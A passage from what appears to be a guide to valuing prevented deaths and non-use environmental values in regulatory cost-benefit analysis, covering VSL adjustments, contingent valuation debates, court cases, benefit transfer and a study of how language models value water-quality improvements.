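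A model can easily take a real number from these documents and misuse it. EPA's page on the subject, last updated in January 2026, gives a VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is the same estimate as the $10.7 million. The $13.7 million in the wetland example is the Transportation Department's value for 2024, so it is already a year old. The same number also happens to be the upper end of the range in the HHS literature review, in 2013 dollars. A citation to either source would lead to a page that contains "$13.7 million", but only the Transportation Department's page would support using it as a central value.

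### Bringing an old value up to date

Agencies adjust an old VSL for inflation and, in most cases, for the fact that people pay more for safety as they get richer:

new VSL = old VSL × (new prices ÷ old prices) × (new real income ÷ old real income)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity. A 10 percent rise in real income raises the VSL by 10 percent if ε is 1.0 and by about 4 percent if ε is 0.4.

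HHS started from $9.0 million in 2013. Consumer prices rose by about 38 percent from then to 2025, and real earnings by about 12 percent. HHS uses an elasticity of 1.0, so

$9.0 million × 1.38 × 1.12 = about $14 million

With an elasticity of 0.4, the result would be about $13 million. For later years, Kearsley keeps prices in 2025 dollars and assumes real earnings grow by 1.117 percent a year, so preventing a death in 2030 is worth $14.0 million × 1.01117⁵ = $14.8 million.

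The formula also explains much of the gap between the agencies. Prices rose by about 10 percent between 2022 and 2025, which brings EPA's $10.7 million to about $11.8 million. Adding the 12 percent growth in earnings since 2013 would bring it to about $13.2 million. EPA lets analysts adjust for income growth within an analysis, and has used elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0, but its headline figure doesn't include an income adjustment. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of studies.

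### One value for a whole government

The British Treasury tells all departments to use the same Value of a Prevented Fatality, the British name for the VSL. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) refers them to a transport ministry spreadsheet for the latest figure. Sharing a value across sectors dates back to at least 2002, when a minister told Parliament that his department used £1.14 million for both road and rail deaths (Hansard (2002)).

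*Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial. This is a rough guide to the British value of preventing a death. At $1.30 to the pound, it is about $2.9 million, a fifth of the Transportation Department's VSL.

Britons are poorer than Americans on average, but the difference in method probably explains more of the fivefold gap between the two countries' values. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the British value to a very small survey from the 1990s and recommends a new survey. Standardisation gave Britain consistency between roads and railways, but it also spread one weak estimate through the whole government. A model that used the British figure for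 an American rule would cut the estimated benefit by four-fifths. Models may also rank lives by country on their own, which requires a separate test.

### The discount for older people

EPA's 2002 and 2003 analyses of the Clear Skies proposal, President George W. Bush's plan to limit pollution from power plants, included an alternative estimate that valued preventing a death at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people 70 or older. The 37 percent reduction came from a 1980s British survey. Opponents called it the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would stop using it.

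John Graham, who ran OIRA, followed on May 30 with a memorandum to agencies, "Benefit-Cost Methods and Lifesaving Rules". The White House's *Regulatory Matters* page lists it among OIRA's policies. Graham advised against the age adjustment, but he encouraged agencies to show results by years of life gained as well as by deaths prevented, and to use a larger value per year of life for older people. Circular A-4 adopted the same position that September.

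Theory alone doesn't settle whether an older person would pay less to reduce her risk of death. She has fewer years to gain, which is the case for a discount, but she may also have more savings and fewer years in which to spend them. The evidence is mixed too. EPA cites wage studies in which the VSL peaks in middle age, others in which it rises with age, and a survey in which people aged 70 and over would pay 20 percent less, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither the theory nor the evidence supports a 37 percent cut in a main estimate.

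### EPA's quiet reduction

A year later, EPA's air office started using a lower VSL for people of all ages. It took $1 million from the lower part of the range in one review of wage studies and $10 million from the upper part of the range in another, and used the midpoint, $5.5 million. In 2006 dollars that was $6.6 million, about 11 percent less than the agency's official $7.4 million.

The air office had a reasonable case for reconsidering the value, since the reviews covered newer research and a third one had a mean of $5.4 million. But EPA neither changed its official guidance nor sent the new figure to its Science Advisory Board. Meanwhile, the rest of the agency could value the same death at the higher figure. EPA returned to the official value in 2008. Its own record of the episode contains a small but relevant error, because the web page gives the $5.5 million in 1999 dollars and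 the guidelines give it in 2000 dollars.

### Counting years instead of deaths

A value per statistical life-year divides the VSL by the number of years a typical person has left, after discounting. HHS uses a 40-year-old, who can expect 40.7 more years. At 3 percent these are worth 23.1 years today, and at 7 percent 13.7 years:

$14.1 million ÷ 23.1 = about $611,000 per year

$14.1 million ÷ 13.7 = about $1,030,000 per year

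The life-year value therefore rises with the discount rate, and a model that combines a value of $1,030,000 with a 3 percent rate will overestimate the benefit by more than two-thirds.

For someone with ten years to live, the 3 percent figure gives about $5.2 million, little more than a third of the VSL. This is in effect another senior discount, larger than the 37 percent one that EPA dropped. It follows from assuming that every year of life is worth the same. EPA finds too little support for that assumption and doesn't recommend the method.

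The VSL, by contrast, can overstate the benefit of delaying a death briefly. Suppose a rule on summer smog delays some deaths by two weeks. The VSL counts each delay as $14.1 million, while the life-year method counts it as about $23,000. Viscusi rejects arbitrary discounts for older people but accepts life-year values for small changes in life expectancy like these. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Health and wellbeing approaches* (2026) similarly suggests using the value per death where a measure mainly prevents deaths, the life-year value where it changes how long people live, and quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) where it also changes their health. A QALY is one year in perfect health, so two years at half of perfect health count as one.

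The rule of thumb is sensible, but the cases overlap because preventing a death always changes how long someone lives. Chilton and colleagues point out that a government using one fixed value per death and another per life-year will value safety inconsistently between projects. They also found published life-year values from £216 to £230,113, so a model asked what the literature supports could cite a source for almost any figure in that range. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) sets out a method for deriving all three measures from the same people's preferences. Until someone does this on a large scale, an agency that uses life-years should show the VSL result next to them.

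Britain's official QALY values also vary. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025), the health ministry used £70,000 in its 2024 analysis of raising the legal age for buying tobacco, while the body that assesses medicines for the health service generally uses £20,000 to £30,000. The committee adds that QALYs can undervalue treatment for disabled and older people who may never reach perfect health.

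### Higher values for cancer and children

People may pay more to avoid cancer than a sudden accident, because of the long illness and the dread. EPA said in its 2010 white paper that the evidence was strong enough to add a cancer premium. Britain's workplace safety regulator had already doubled its value for cancer deaths in 2001. But EPA's current guidelines keep all such adjustments out of the main estimate. Its Science Advisory Board found support for only two adjustments, raising the value as incomes grow and discounting deaths that a rule prevents later.

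Cancer rules usually need both an income-growth adjustment and discounting. If a rule reduces exposure in 2026 and prevents deaths in 2046, HHS's growth rate raises the VSL from $14.1 million to $17.6 million by 2046. Discounted to 2026, that is about $9.7 million at 3 percent or $4.6 million at 7 percent. A model that ignores the delay will use $14.1 million, and one that discounts but omits income growth will get $7.8 million at 3 percent.

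In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value of preventing a child's death at twice the adult figure, a larger premium than any for cancer in American guidance. It withdrew the policy on February 24, 2026, saying the method had inflated benefits by "double-counting" children and exposed its rules to legal risk, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CPSC reverses methodology to measure benefits of safety regulations* reports. According to Power 107's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children's lives*, a toy trade association had opposed the policy, as had one of the researchers whose work the commission relied on.

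The commission counted each child once but at a higher value, so "double-counting" is the wrong name for what it did. Many parents would pay more to protect a child than themselves, and Circular A-4 says that values for children should be at least as high as those for adults. But EPA considers the research too limited to support a separate figure for children. A doubled value therefore belongs in a sensitivity test, to show how much of the rule's benefit depends on it.

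### The case against any price

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, argue in their book *Priceless* (2004) that governments should not put a price on preventing a death at all. Setting a price implies that a death is acceptable whenever someone else gains enough from it, which is not how people treat killing in any other setting. A roofer's wage is no guide to what a factory owes a child who breathes its smoke, because the roofer agreed to his risk and is paid for it, while the child did not agree and gets nothing. Calling the deaths statistical doesn't change this, because the people who die are real even if nobody can identify them in advance. Ackerman and Heinzerling also object that discounting reduces the value of preventing deaths in the distant future to almost nothing, and that a precise total conceals moral choices citizens ought to debate. They prefer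 rules that require the best pollution controls an industry can afford.

Economists reply that money and staff are limited, so every safety rule has to stop somewhere. If one programme prevents 20 deaths for $100 million and another prevents five for the same amount, choosing the second means 15 more people die. This is a good reason to count deaths, but an official can compare 20 with five without putting a price on them. A price becomes necessary when the alternative is to leave the money with households, who would spend some of it on safety and the rest on other things. Requiring "the best controls an industry can afford" also implies a price, because someone has to decide when a further gain in safety costs too much. Economists add that the value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what people would pay to reduce their own small risks and doesn't give anyone permission to kill.

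HM Treasury adds that leaving risk to life out of an appraisal "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value". The R Street Institute describes EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on deaths from air pollution in the same terms. Ackerman and Heinzerling could fairly answer that they object to calculating a total at all, and never proposed keeping the dollar costs while dropping the deaths.

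Willingness to pay can't settle who may impose a risk on whom, and Congress has acted on that view in laws that forbid regulators to weigh costs. But an agency that publishes a total needs to put a dollar value on preventing a death, and readers need to see the value it used.

### What to check in a model's draft

The reviewer should start with the agency's own guidance and check every use of the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the text, tables and code against it.

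| Check | What should be there | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The agency's current guidance, with the figure used as that guidance intends | An upper bound cited as a central value |
| Dollar year | The same year as the costs | EPA's $7.4 million, left in 2006 dollars |
| Income adjustment | One elasticity, applied once | Growth added to HHS's 2030 value, which already includes it, giving $15.6 million instead of $14.8 million |
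| Delay | Deaths in the years when the health evidence places them | All deaths prevented in the first year |
| Age | One value for all ages in the main estimate | A discount or a doubled value copied from a withdrawn policy |
| Consistency | The value the agency uses in its other current rules | A new value in the final rule and an old one in its appendix |

The check for delay takes the most work because it needs a health scientist as well as an economist. For a cancer rule, it can also change the result more than all the other checks.

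Some departures from the standard value are reasonable. Adjustments for income growth and delay belong in the main estimate. For a rule that postpones deaths by days or months, an agency can use life-years if it shows the VSL result next to them. It can test a cancer premium, a higher value for children or a different elasticity outside the main total, and in any case it should run the analysis with the published low and high values. When two departments write a rule together and their values differ, they can use one and also report the result with the other.

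Under current guidance, an agency's main estimate should not use a lower value for people who are old, ill or poor. It also should not use a value adopted for a single rule, even if a good new study supports it. If the study is convincing, the agency should send it for peer review, change its guidance, and apply the new value to every open rule on the same day, including rules that would then fail the cost-benefit test.

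## Checking the value people place on nature they do not use

Wages give economists some evidence of what people will pay for safety, but people's spending gives almost no evidence of non-use values, such as the Ohio woman's wish to keep a distant whale population alive.

Charitable donations are the closest thing to a market record of how much people value nature they do not use. Doshi, in *Making the Sale on Contingent Valuation*, cites $3.53 billion in donations to environmental and wildlife groups in 1994, about four cents of every $100 Americans earned. But a donor who cares about whales can't tell whether her $20 will protect them, and she can enjoy knowing they are safe even if other people paid. Doshi therefore treats donations as a lower bound on that value.

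The alternative is to ask people. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a programme that doesn't exist yet and ask respondents whether they would pay for it. Economists have run thousands of these surveys in more than 130 countries, so a language model searching for a non-use value will nearly always find one.

### From one question to a national total

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The state hired economists to estimate what Americans would pay to avoid another spill like it. Carson led the study and describes it in *Contingent Valuation* (2012). The questionnaire was 39 pages long, with another 24 pages of maps, photographs and cards.

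An interviewer told each respondent about the Sound and the damage. She then described a plan to prevent a second spill by having ships escort the tankers. Households would pay for the plan through a one-time tax. Finally, she named a price and asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan. The researchers varied the price at random across respondents.

There are good reasons to ask people for a vote instead of an amount. Few people have ever put a price on a coastline, and someone who cares about it can name a huge sum without having to pay it. Someone asked whether they would vote for the plan if it cost them $30 has no obvious reason to say yes unless it is worth at least $30 to them.

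Suppose a survey of this kind produced the following votes.

| One-time cost to the household | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| $10 | 70 percent |
| $30 | 50 percent |
| $60 | 40 percent |
| $120 | 20 percent |

About 20 percent of households would pay $10 but not $30, and a cautious analyst counts them at $10. Treating the other groups the same way gives the average:

0.20 × $10 + 0.10 × $30 + 0.20 × $60 + 0.20 × $120 = $41

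Multiplying the average by 90 million households gives a total of $3.7 billion. The median, which shows what price would win a vote, is $30 and would give a total of $2.7 billion. Cost-benefit analysis calls for the average because the analysis adds up what everyone would pay. But the average depends heavily on the households that said yes to $120. If they would pay $250 each, the average rises to $67 and the total to $6 billion, but the survey provides no evidence about prices above $120.

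The choice between the median and the average probably explains why published figures for the Exxon Valdez survey differ so much. Doshi reports $31 per household and $2.8 billion in total, close to Carson's own figure of about $3 billion. *Valuing the environment*, Thompson's review of court cases, puts the estimate at about $9 billion. The low figure uses the median, and the high one is about what an average would give. An AI model could cite a real source for either figure.

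Alaska shared the results with Exxon, and the company settled for about $3 billion. The match between the settlement and the survey's estimate is weak evidence that the survey was right, since about $2 billion of the settlement was Exxon's spending on response and restoration, and no court tested the estimate. But the survey shows how much a damage estimate can depend on non-use value, since another team, which included the economist Jerry Hausman, put the direct losses from missed recreation in the Sound at $4 million.

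After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) commissioned a larger survey. Households would pay $17.2 billion to prevent another such spill, according to Kerry Smith, one of the survey's authors, in *Value of damage caused by BP oil spill* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2017). The researchers multiplied an average of $153 per household by about 112.6 million households, so every extra dollar in the average adds more than $100 million to the total. The total includes some use value because some respondents visit the Gulf.

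BP's 2016 settlement with the federal and state governments included up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, which the governments had calculated from the cost of restoration projects in the Gulf. The $17.2 billion is what people would pay to prevent the damage from happening again, so the two figures can differ without either being wrong.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

William Desvousges and colleagues produced the best-known evidence against these surveys when they asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay for a programme to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. They told one group that the programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

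Economists call this scope insensitivity. Critics think respondents were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which is the same however many birds it saves. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had earlier found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one region.

Carson blames the wording of the bird survey. The researchers also told respondents that the birds made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, and an ecologist might well have treated all three losses as minor. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a mall with losses of 1 percent and 10 percent, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger one. This is good evidence against the claim that people never respond to scope. It also means that a few words about percentages can change the value people place on a bird, which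 makes that value hard to use in a rule about different birds.

A scope test gives separate groups of respondents different amounts of the same good and compares their answers. By 1997 Carson had found 30 such comparisons in which people would pay more for the larger amount. In two large surveys, one about DDT (an insecticide) off Los Angeles and one about an Australian conservation zone, they would pay almost twice as much. In the Deepwater Horizon survey, respondents who heard a shorter list of injuries would pay $136. The $153 figure came from respondents whose list also included harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and other animals.

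A difference can be statistically significant and still be implausibly small, and it is hard to say how much those dolphins and corals should add to the value. An increase of only an eighth may mean that people strongly want to prevent oil spills in general and add a little for each extra injury. But the same increase is reasonable if people care most about the first injuries on the list. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

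### What the 1993 panel required

NOAA asked six experts for advice on whether to allow contingent valuation under its new rules on oil spills. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, accepted much of the criticism. They cited an experiment on two Montana rivers in which more people said they would contribute than did when researchers asked for cash, although those who gave paid about as much as the others had promised. In a survey about strawberries, an ordinary market good, respondents overstated how much they would buy by as much as 50 percent.

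The panel nevertheless concluded that a well-made survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". It set out demanding conditions. Researchers should:

- draw a random sample of the affected population, get most of the people in it to answer, and preferably interview them in person;
- describe the damage and the programme accurately, and test the questionnaire and photographs beforehand;
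- ask for a vote on a stated payment, allow people not to answer, and then ask why they voted as they did;
- remind respondents, just before the vote, of similar places that remain undamaged;
- choose the option that gives the lower value when a design choice is unclear;
- publish the exact wording and response rates, and make the data available.

The panel also wanted surveys to remind people that the payment would leave them less to spend on other things, but thought even the best existing surveys did this badly. The panel would consider a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer, if they misunderstood the task or didn't believe the scenario, if their reasons for voting had nothing to do with cost or value, or if their answers varied too little with the size of the damage. The survey's designers had to prove that their survey avoided these faults.

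Carson notes that most of the conditions follow the procedures of the Exxon Valdez study, and that the scope test is the main addition. NOAA later proposed to define that test as a statistically significant difference. Four panel members objected that this was not what they had meant by an adequate response.

The panel also raised a problem with valuing programmes one at a time. A household might really pay $50 to prevent one oil spill if that were the only programme on offer, but it would not pay $5,000 for a hundred environmental programmes at $50 each. An agency that uses a separate survey value for every rule can therefore count the same household's money many times.

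### Whether some number is better than none

In *Contingent Valuation* (1994), Diamond and Hausman argued that these surveys were unsuitable for either damage claims or cost-benefit analysis. They wanted surveys to pass an adding-up test. Suppose people would pay $60 to clean up a river and a lake together, and $40 for the river alone. Once they have paid for the river, they should be willing to pay $20 more for the lake. If they offer $45, the separate amounts add up to $85 instead of $60, so at least one of the answers can't be right.

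By 2012, in a second article titled *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman had downgraded the surveys from "dubious" to "hopeless". He objected that people overstate what they would pay when the payment isn't real, demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and still give answers that respond too little to scope. He thinks respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers solve these problems, he would give the surveys "zero weight in public decision-making" and rely on experts, restoration costs and the political process.

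Carson answered each point in the same issue of the journal. Economic theory predicts a large gap between what people will pay for a good and what they will accept to give it up when the good has no close substitute, and researchers find similar gaps when real money changes hands. Students in one experiment failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza, so the problem isn't limited to surveys about nature. An agency that adds together values for a river and a lake will still get too high a total.

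The evidence on overstatement depends on what respondents believe about the survey. Carson cites a 2005 review in which the typical hypothetical answer was 1.35 times the real payment, though a few studies found much larger gaps. In many of the experiments, researchers had told people that their answers would have no effect. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2009) describes a newer approach that distinguishes such surveys from those in which people believe both that their answers may influence a decision and that they may have to pay.

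Carson also points to 616 comparisons between survey values and values that economists inferred from behaviour, such as the cost of travelling to a lake. The survey values averaged 0.89 times the others. But these comparisons provide little evidence about non-use values, because they cover goods that people use. Carson also found signs that researchers had published selectively, with results clustering near one and at very high ratios. Real ballot measures are a better comparison because they often involve both use and non-use values. In the few American cases, surveys predicted the votes well, and somewhat underestimated support when researchers counted "don't know" as "no".

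In the same issue, Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, reviewed the evidence and judged that a carefully constructed number is now usually more useful than no number. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, replied to Hausman with the more modest claim that the debate is still open. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges and two co-authors over an adding-up test in which the values people placed on the parts summed to much more than the value they placed on the whole.

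Some of the leading researchers have worked for one side or the other. Carson led the government's Exxon Valdez study and has continued to work on damage claims for public agencies. Hausman edited the 1993 volume of research that Exxon sponsored for its case. Both have published enough detail for others to check their arguments, but a model summarising the literature may omit these connections.

For rulemaking, Kling and her colleagues have the better argument, because agencies usually end up treating an effect as worth nothing if they don't put a number on it. The surveys are good evidence that Americans would pay something substantial to prevent a major oil spill, but much weaker evidence of what they would pay to save one more bird, which is the kind of figure an impact analysis often needs.

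### What courts have done with surveys in damage claims

In a damage claim, a government acts as trustee for the public and asks a polluter to pay. The judge or jury weighs the survey as evidence, and the polluter's experts can challenge it.

The leading case, *State of Ohio, Petitioner, v. United States Department of the Interior* (1989), concerned the Interior Department's rules for calculating damages for harm to natural resources. The rules limited damages to the cost of restoring the resource or the value of its lost uses, whichever was less, and favored market prices for valuing those uses. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down both provisions. It pointed out that under these rules a dead fur seal would be worth $15, the price of its pelt, and held that Congress had preferred restoration costs and wanted damages to reflect the whole loss. The court also ruled that the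 department couldn't exclude existence values just because no one uses the resource, since people benefit from knowing it is there. Trustees could add up all reliably calculated values if they didn't count anything twice.

Industry groups argued that contingent valuation was speculative and would exaggerate damages. The court upheld it as a "best available procedure" because the department had studied the criticisms, changed its rules in response and required professional work. The court thought better survey questions could deal with overstatement. It reviewed a rule that allowed surveys, not a particular survey, so the decision doesn't show that any given estimate is sound.

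In *Idaho v. Southern Refrigerated Transport* (1991), a federal court refused to award the state the existence value of steelhead trout killed when a truck spilled a fungicide into the Little Salmon River. The state had relied on a survey about doubling salmon and steelhead runs across the Columbia River basin. The survey had not measured the loss of those fish in that river, and the court considered it speculative to apply the result there. A model that transfers a value from one study to another place can easily make the same mistake.

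NOAA issued its own oil-spill rules in 1996, which focused on restoration and let trustees use contingent valuation if it was reliable and valid for the particular spill. Companies objected that the agency should have restricted surveys more tightly. In *General Electric v. Department of Commerce* (1997), the appeals court in Washington upheld this part of the rules but sent other parts back. The court held that the agency could set a general standard of reliability and leave the quality of each survey to be judged case by case.

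Thompson reviewed the cases about twelve years after *Ohio* and found only two courts that had ruled on a specific survey in a damage claim. Both had rejected the survey. One was the Idaho court, and the other excluded the survey about DDT off Los Angeles even though it had passed its scope test. Two cases are too few to show how courts would treat the best surveys. There are so few partly because companies such as Exxon settle before trial.

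### The fish in the cooling water

A court reviewing a challenge to a rule decides whether the statute allows the agency to weigh the value people place on nature they do not use at all, and whether the agency gave adequate reasons for what it did. The court does not set the value itself. The fullest example is a long dispute over power plants, which kill large numbers of fish, eggs and larvae when they draw in river and sea water for cooling.

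The Clean Water Act requires the "best technology available" for minimising this harm. In 2004 EPA set standards for large existing plants that would cost about $389 million a year. It declined to require closed-cycle cooling, which reuses water and kills far fewer fish, because that would have cost about nine times as much. EPA put the annual benefits of its standards at $83 million, but that figure covered only the 1.8 percent of affected fish and shellfish that belonged to species people catch, and assigned no value to the rest.

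In 2007 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that the statute didn't allow EPA to choose a standard by comparing costs with benefits. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), finding that the "best" technology could reasonably mean the most efficient one and that Congress had not forbidden cost-benefit analysis by staying silent about it. The Court did not need to decide how EPA should value the fish. Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that EPA had earlier tried to value all the aquatic life and arrived at $735 million. That estimate was higher than the cost of the standards, while the other estimate of the benefits was far below it.

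EPA then ran its own stated-preference survey. It mailed households questionnaires that asked them to choose between policies that would save different numbers of fish at different costs. The preliminary results, which EPA published in 2012, implied much larger benefits than its other methods had. But when EPA issued the final rule in 2014, it did not rely on the survey or include the results in its main comparison, which showed benefits of about $30 million a year and costs of about $275 million. EPA concluded that the benefits justified the costs after considering benefits it had not priced.

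Environmental groups and companies both challenged the rule, but the Second Circuit upheld it in 2018 in *Cooling Water Intake Structure Coalition v. EPA*. The judges accepted EPA's reasons for not requiring closed-cycle cooling everywhere, which included a shortage of land at some plants, the short remaining life of others, and extra air pollution. The court didn't have to decide whether the survey was sound because EPA had not relied on it.

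No court has required EPA to use a non-use survey in this kind of rule or barred it from using one. An agency that doubts its own survey could show the result beside the main total and explain its doubts. Readers would then know that including the value of uncaught fish might change the conclusion.

### Five tests for a value that a model has transferred

A model drafting an analysis will usually take non-use values from existing surveys, a method called benefit transfer. Suppose a rule would add 5,000 salmon a year to a river in a state with one million households. The model finds a survey from another state in which households would each pay $30 once to raise a river's salmon run from 50,000 to 100,000. It multiplies $30 by the 130 million households in the United States and reports a benefit of $3.9 billion.

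The economist should first find the original study and read it, including the questionnaire. Numbers can circulate for years without a study to support them. A file from the Exxon Valdez case, *Summary of Existing Unit Value Estimates for Selected Species*, lists prices for individual animals. Some are state agencies' figures that the compilers took from a later publication, and for others the file gives only "Origin of value unknown". A model could present such an entry as an established value, with a citation. If nobody can find the study, the economist should remove the value from the main estimate. Otherwise, the economist needs to check whether people would pay once or every year, whether a figure such as $30 is a median or an average, and how many people refused to answer. If $30 is the average among the 40 percent who responded, and the others would pay nothing, the true average is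 $12.

Next, she compares the good valued in the survey with the good the rule affects. People may pay a lot to save the last wild salmon in a river and very little for more hatchery fish in a river that already has plenty, though a database labels both "salmon". The survey's description of the fish, the threat to them and the available substitutes has to fit the rule, and a biologist should help judge whether it does.

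The size of the change also has to match the one in the survey. The rule would add a tenth as many fish as the programme in the survey. Keeping the full $30 assumes that people don't care about the number of fish, while cutting it to $3 assumes that every fish is worth the same. The scope evidence supports neither assumption. Dividing a survey value into a price per animal is especially risky. In the bird study, $80 for 2,000 birds is four cents per bird for each household, and $88 for 200,000 birds is about 0.04 cents. A model could take either price from the same study, though one is about 90 times the other. If no study covers a change of similar size, the economist can give $3 to $30 as a rough range, but she should explain that the true value could lie outside it.

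The choice of population is usually the largest source of error. The survey covered one state, so it doesn't measure how households 2,000 miles away value the resource. Arrow and colleagues describe a study of a spill off the Pacific coast that sampled only Washington and British Columbia. They suggest that its designers may have expected low values elsewhere, or that the two governments paying for it were interested only in their own residents. Either is a reason not to extend the result to the whole country without evidence. Counting only the one million households in the affected state gives a benefit of $3 million to $30 million, at most one 130th of the model's figure. Benefits to a wider region should be calculated separately, with lower values for distant households if studies support them.

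The last test is for double counting. Some people in the survey fish for salmon, so their $30 may already include the pleasure of fishing. If the draft also has a line for recreational fishing, it could count that pleasure twice. Adding a value for "healthy rivers" from another survey also double counts if its respondents were thinking of salmon. The economist should also check the agency's other rules for the same households, because the panel warned about asking them to pay for everything separately.

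A transferred value that passes all five tests can go into the main estimate with its range. If it fails any of them, the agency shouldn't set it to zero by default. The agency can instead report the 5,000 salmon and ask, as with the wetland, whether they are worth the break-even amount per household.

If the decision depends on the answer, the agency should consider a new survey. This will take time, because federal law generally requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people. Generating responses with an AI model would be faster, but they would be evidence of what people are willing to pay only if the agency had first checked them against real respondents.

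## Testing the model's own valuations

An agency can check a model's arithmetic with a spreadsheet, but there is no agreed correct value for a cleaner river. Surveys of people come closest to providing one, and economists still dispute those. An agency therefore needs to test separately whether a model's valuations are consistent with each other, whether they stay the same when nothing relevant changes, and how far they are from estimates economists accept. A model can do well on one test and badly on the others. For example, a model that valued every river at $1 million per household would give perfectly stable answers that were far above accepted estimates.

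### Advising, imitating and choosing

A tester first has to decide what job the model is doing, because the right answer depends on the job. A model that advises a household should never recommend paying less for a plan that delivers more than for one that delivers less. A model that imitates survey respondents should reproduce their mistakes too, so if respondents offer about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, the model should do the same.

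Researchers can also ask a model to choose between two outcomes. Household or survey data cannot show that such a choice is wrong, but a pattern in the choices may reveal a bias that would affect a cost-benefit analysis the model drafts.

When a model drafts an impact analysis, the agency mostly wants it to copy values from the parameter file and flag any that are missing. The experiments below show what a model might do if it filled in a missing value by itself, but none of them tests copying or flagging.

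### Six models vote on clean water

Economists who run stated-preference surveys have spent decades judging answers they can't check against the truth. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these survey economists' methods to language models. Kling also co-wrote the 2012 review of contingent valuation discussed in the previous section.

Alexander and Kling used a questionnaire that Vossler and colleagues had given to households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. It describes plans to improve water quality and asks for a vote on each plan, given an annual tax that the household would pay for five years. Alexander and Kling told each model that it was advising a family of four. They combined three improvements with three areas: the family's own watershed, another watershed of the same size, and the whole region, which is about 25 times larger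 and includes the family's home. The taxes ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year, and the family's income was $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000.

9 plans × 10 taxes × 3 incomes × 10 repeats × 6 models = 16,200 votes

They took a model's willingness to pay to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes.

The most basic check is whether support falls as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even when the plan would cost a family earning $75,000 a year $3,000 annually. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 percent of the time at $3,000. For most plans, neither model's votes yield a willingness-to-pay estimate, because support never drops below half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the plan covered a distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any price when it covered the family's own watershed. Only the two newest models gave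 sensible answers throughout. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8 percent of the time.

Other checks concerned what the family would get. A plan that does everything another plan does and more should be worth at least as much. The models broke this rule only once, by a margin that chance could explain. All of them valued the distant watershed less than the family's own wherever the researchers could compare the two. But in five of eight comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the local watershed, which is only part of it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that the researchers could score.

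The two newest models matched people's answers much less closely. The table shows yearly willingness to pay for raising water quality by one level. The models were advising a family with an income of $75,000, about the average in the human survey.

| Area | People surveyed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own watershed | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
| Another watershed | $165 | $462 | $925 |
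| Whole region | $300 | $1,463 | $2,066 |

Across all nine plans, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. Improving their own watershed would be worth $1.6 billion to a million households over five years, before discounting, based on the survey, compared with $5.8 billion based on Sonnet 5's value and $8.1 billion based on Terra's. A $4 billion rule would therefore pass a cost-benefit test with either model's value but fail with the survey's.

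People offered slightly less for the whole region than for their own watershed, though the difference was within sampling error. The new models are therefore more coherent on this check than the people they might replace, but coherence is poor evidence that a model's dollar values are realistic.

The models' valuations also rose too steeply with income. Between $35,000 and $75,000, the newest models' income elasticities were between 1.0 and 2.2, while surveys of people usually find values well below one. At an elasticity of 2.2, a family earning $75,000 would pay more than five times as much as one earning $35,000, compared with about 36 percent more at an elasticity of 0.4. An agency that took values from such a model would greatly favour projects in rich areas.

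In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models to name the highest tax worth paying. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year for a family earning $100,000, although it later endorsed $3,000 for a poorer family. When the models could reason before answering instead of giving only a number, Haiku's figures were 2.8 times as high and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. A user who turns on a reasoning mode could more than double an estimated benefit without changing any facts in the analysis.

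Alexander and Kling acknowledge several limits. They used one questionnaire about one good. Many comparisons passed by default because the taxes stopped at $3,000, and the results are noisy because there were only ten votes per tax. They always listed "No" before "Yes", so a habit of picking the second option might explain some of the flat results. A model might also pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, or because its training text included the literature on these tests. The researchers did not test whether a model's answers change when it is told its advice will be acted on, or when the question invites agreement.

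### How the prompt changes the price

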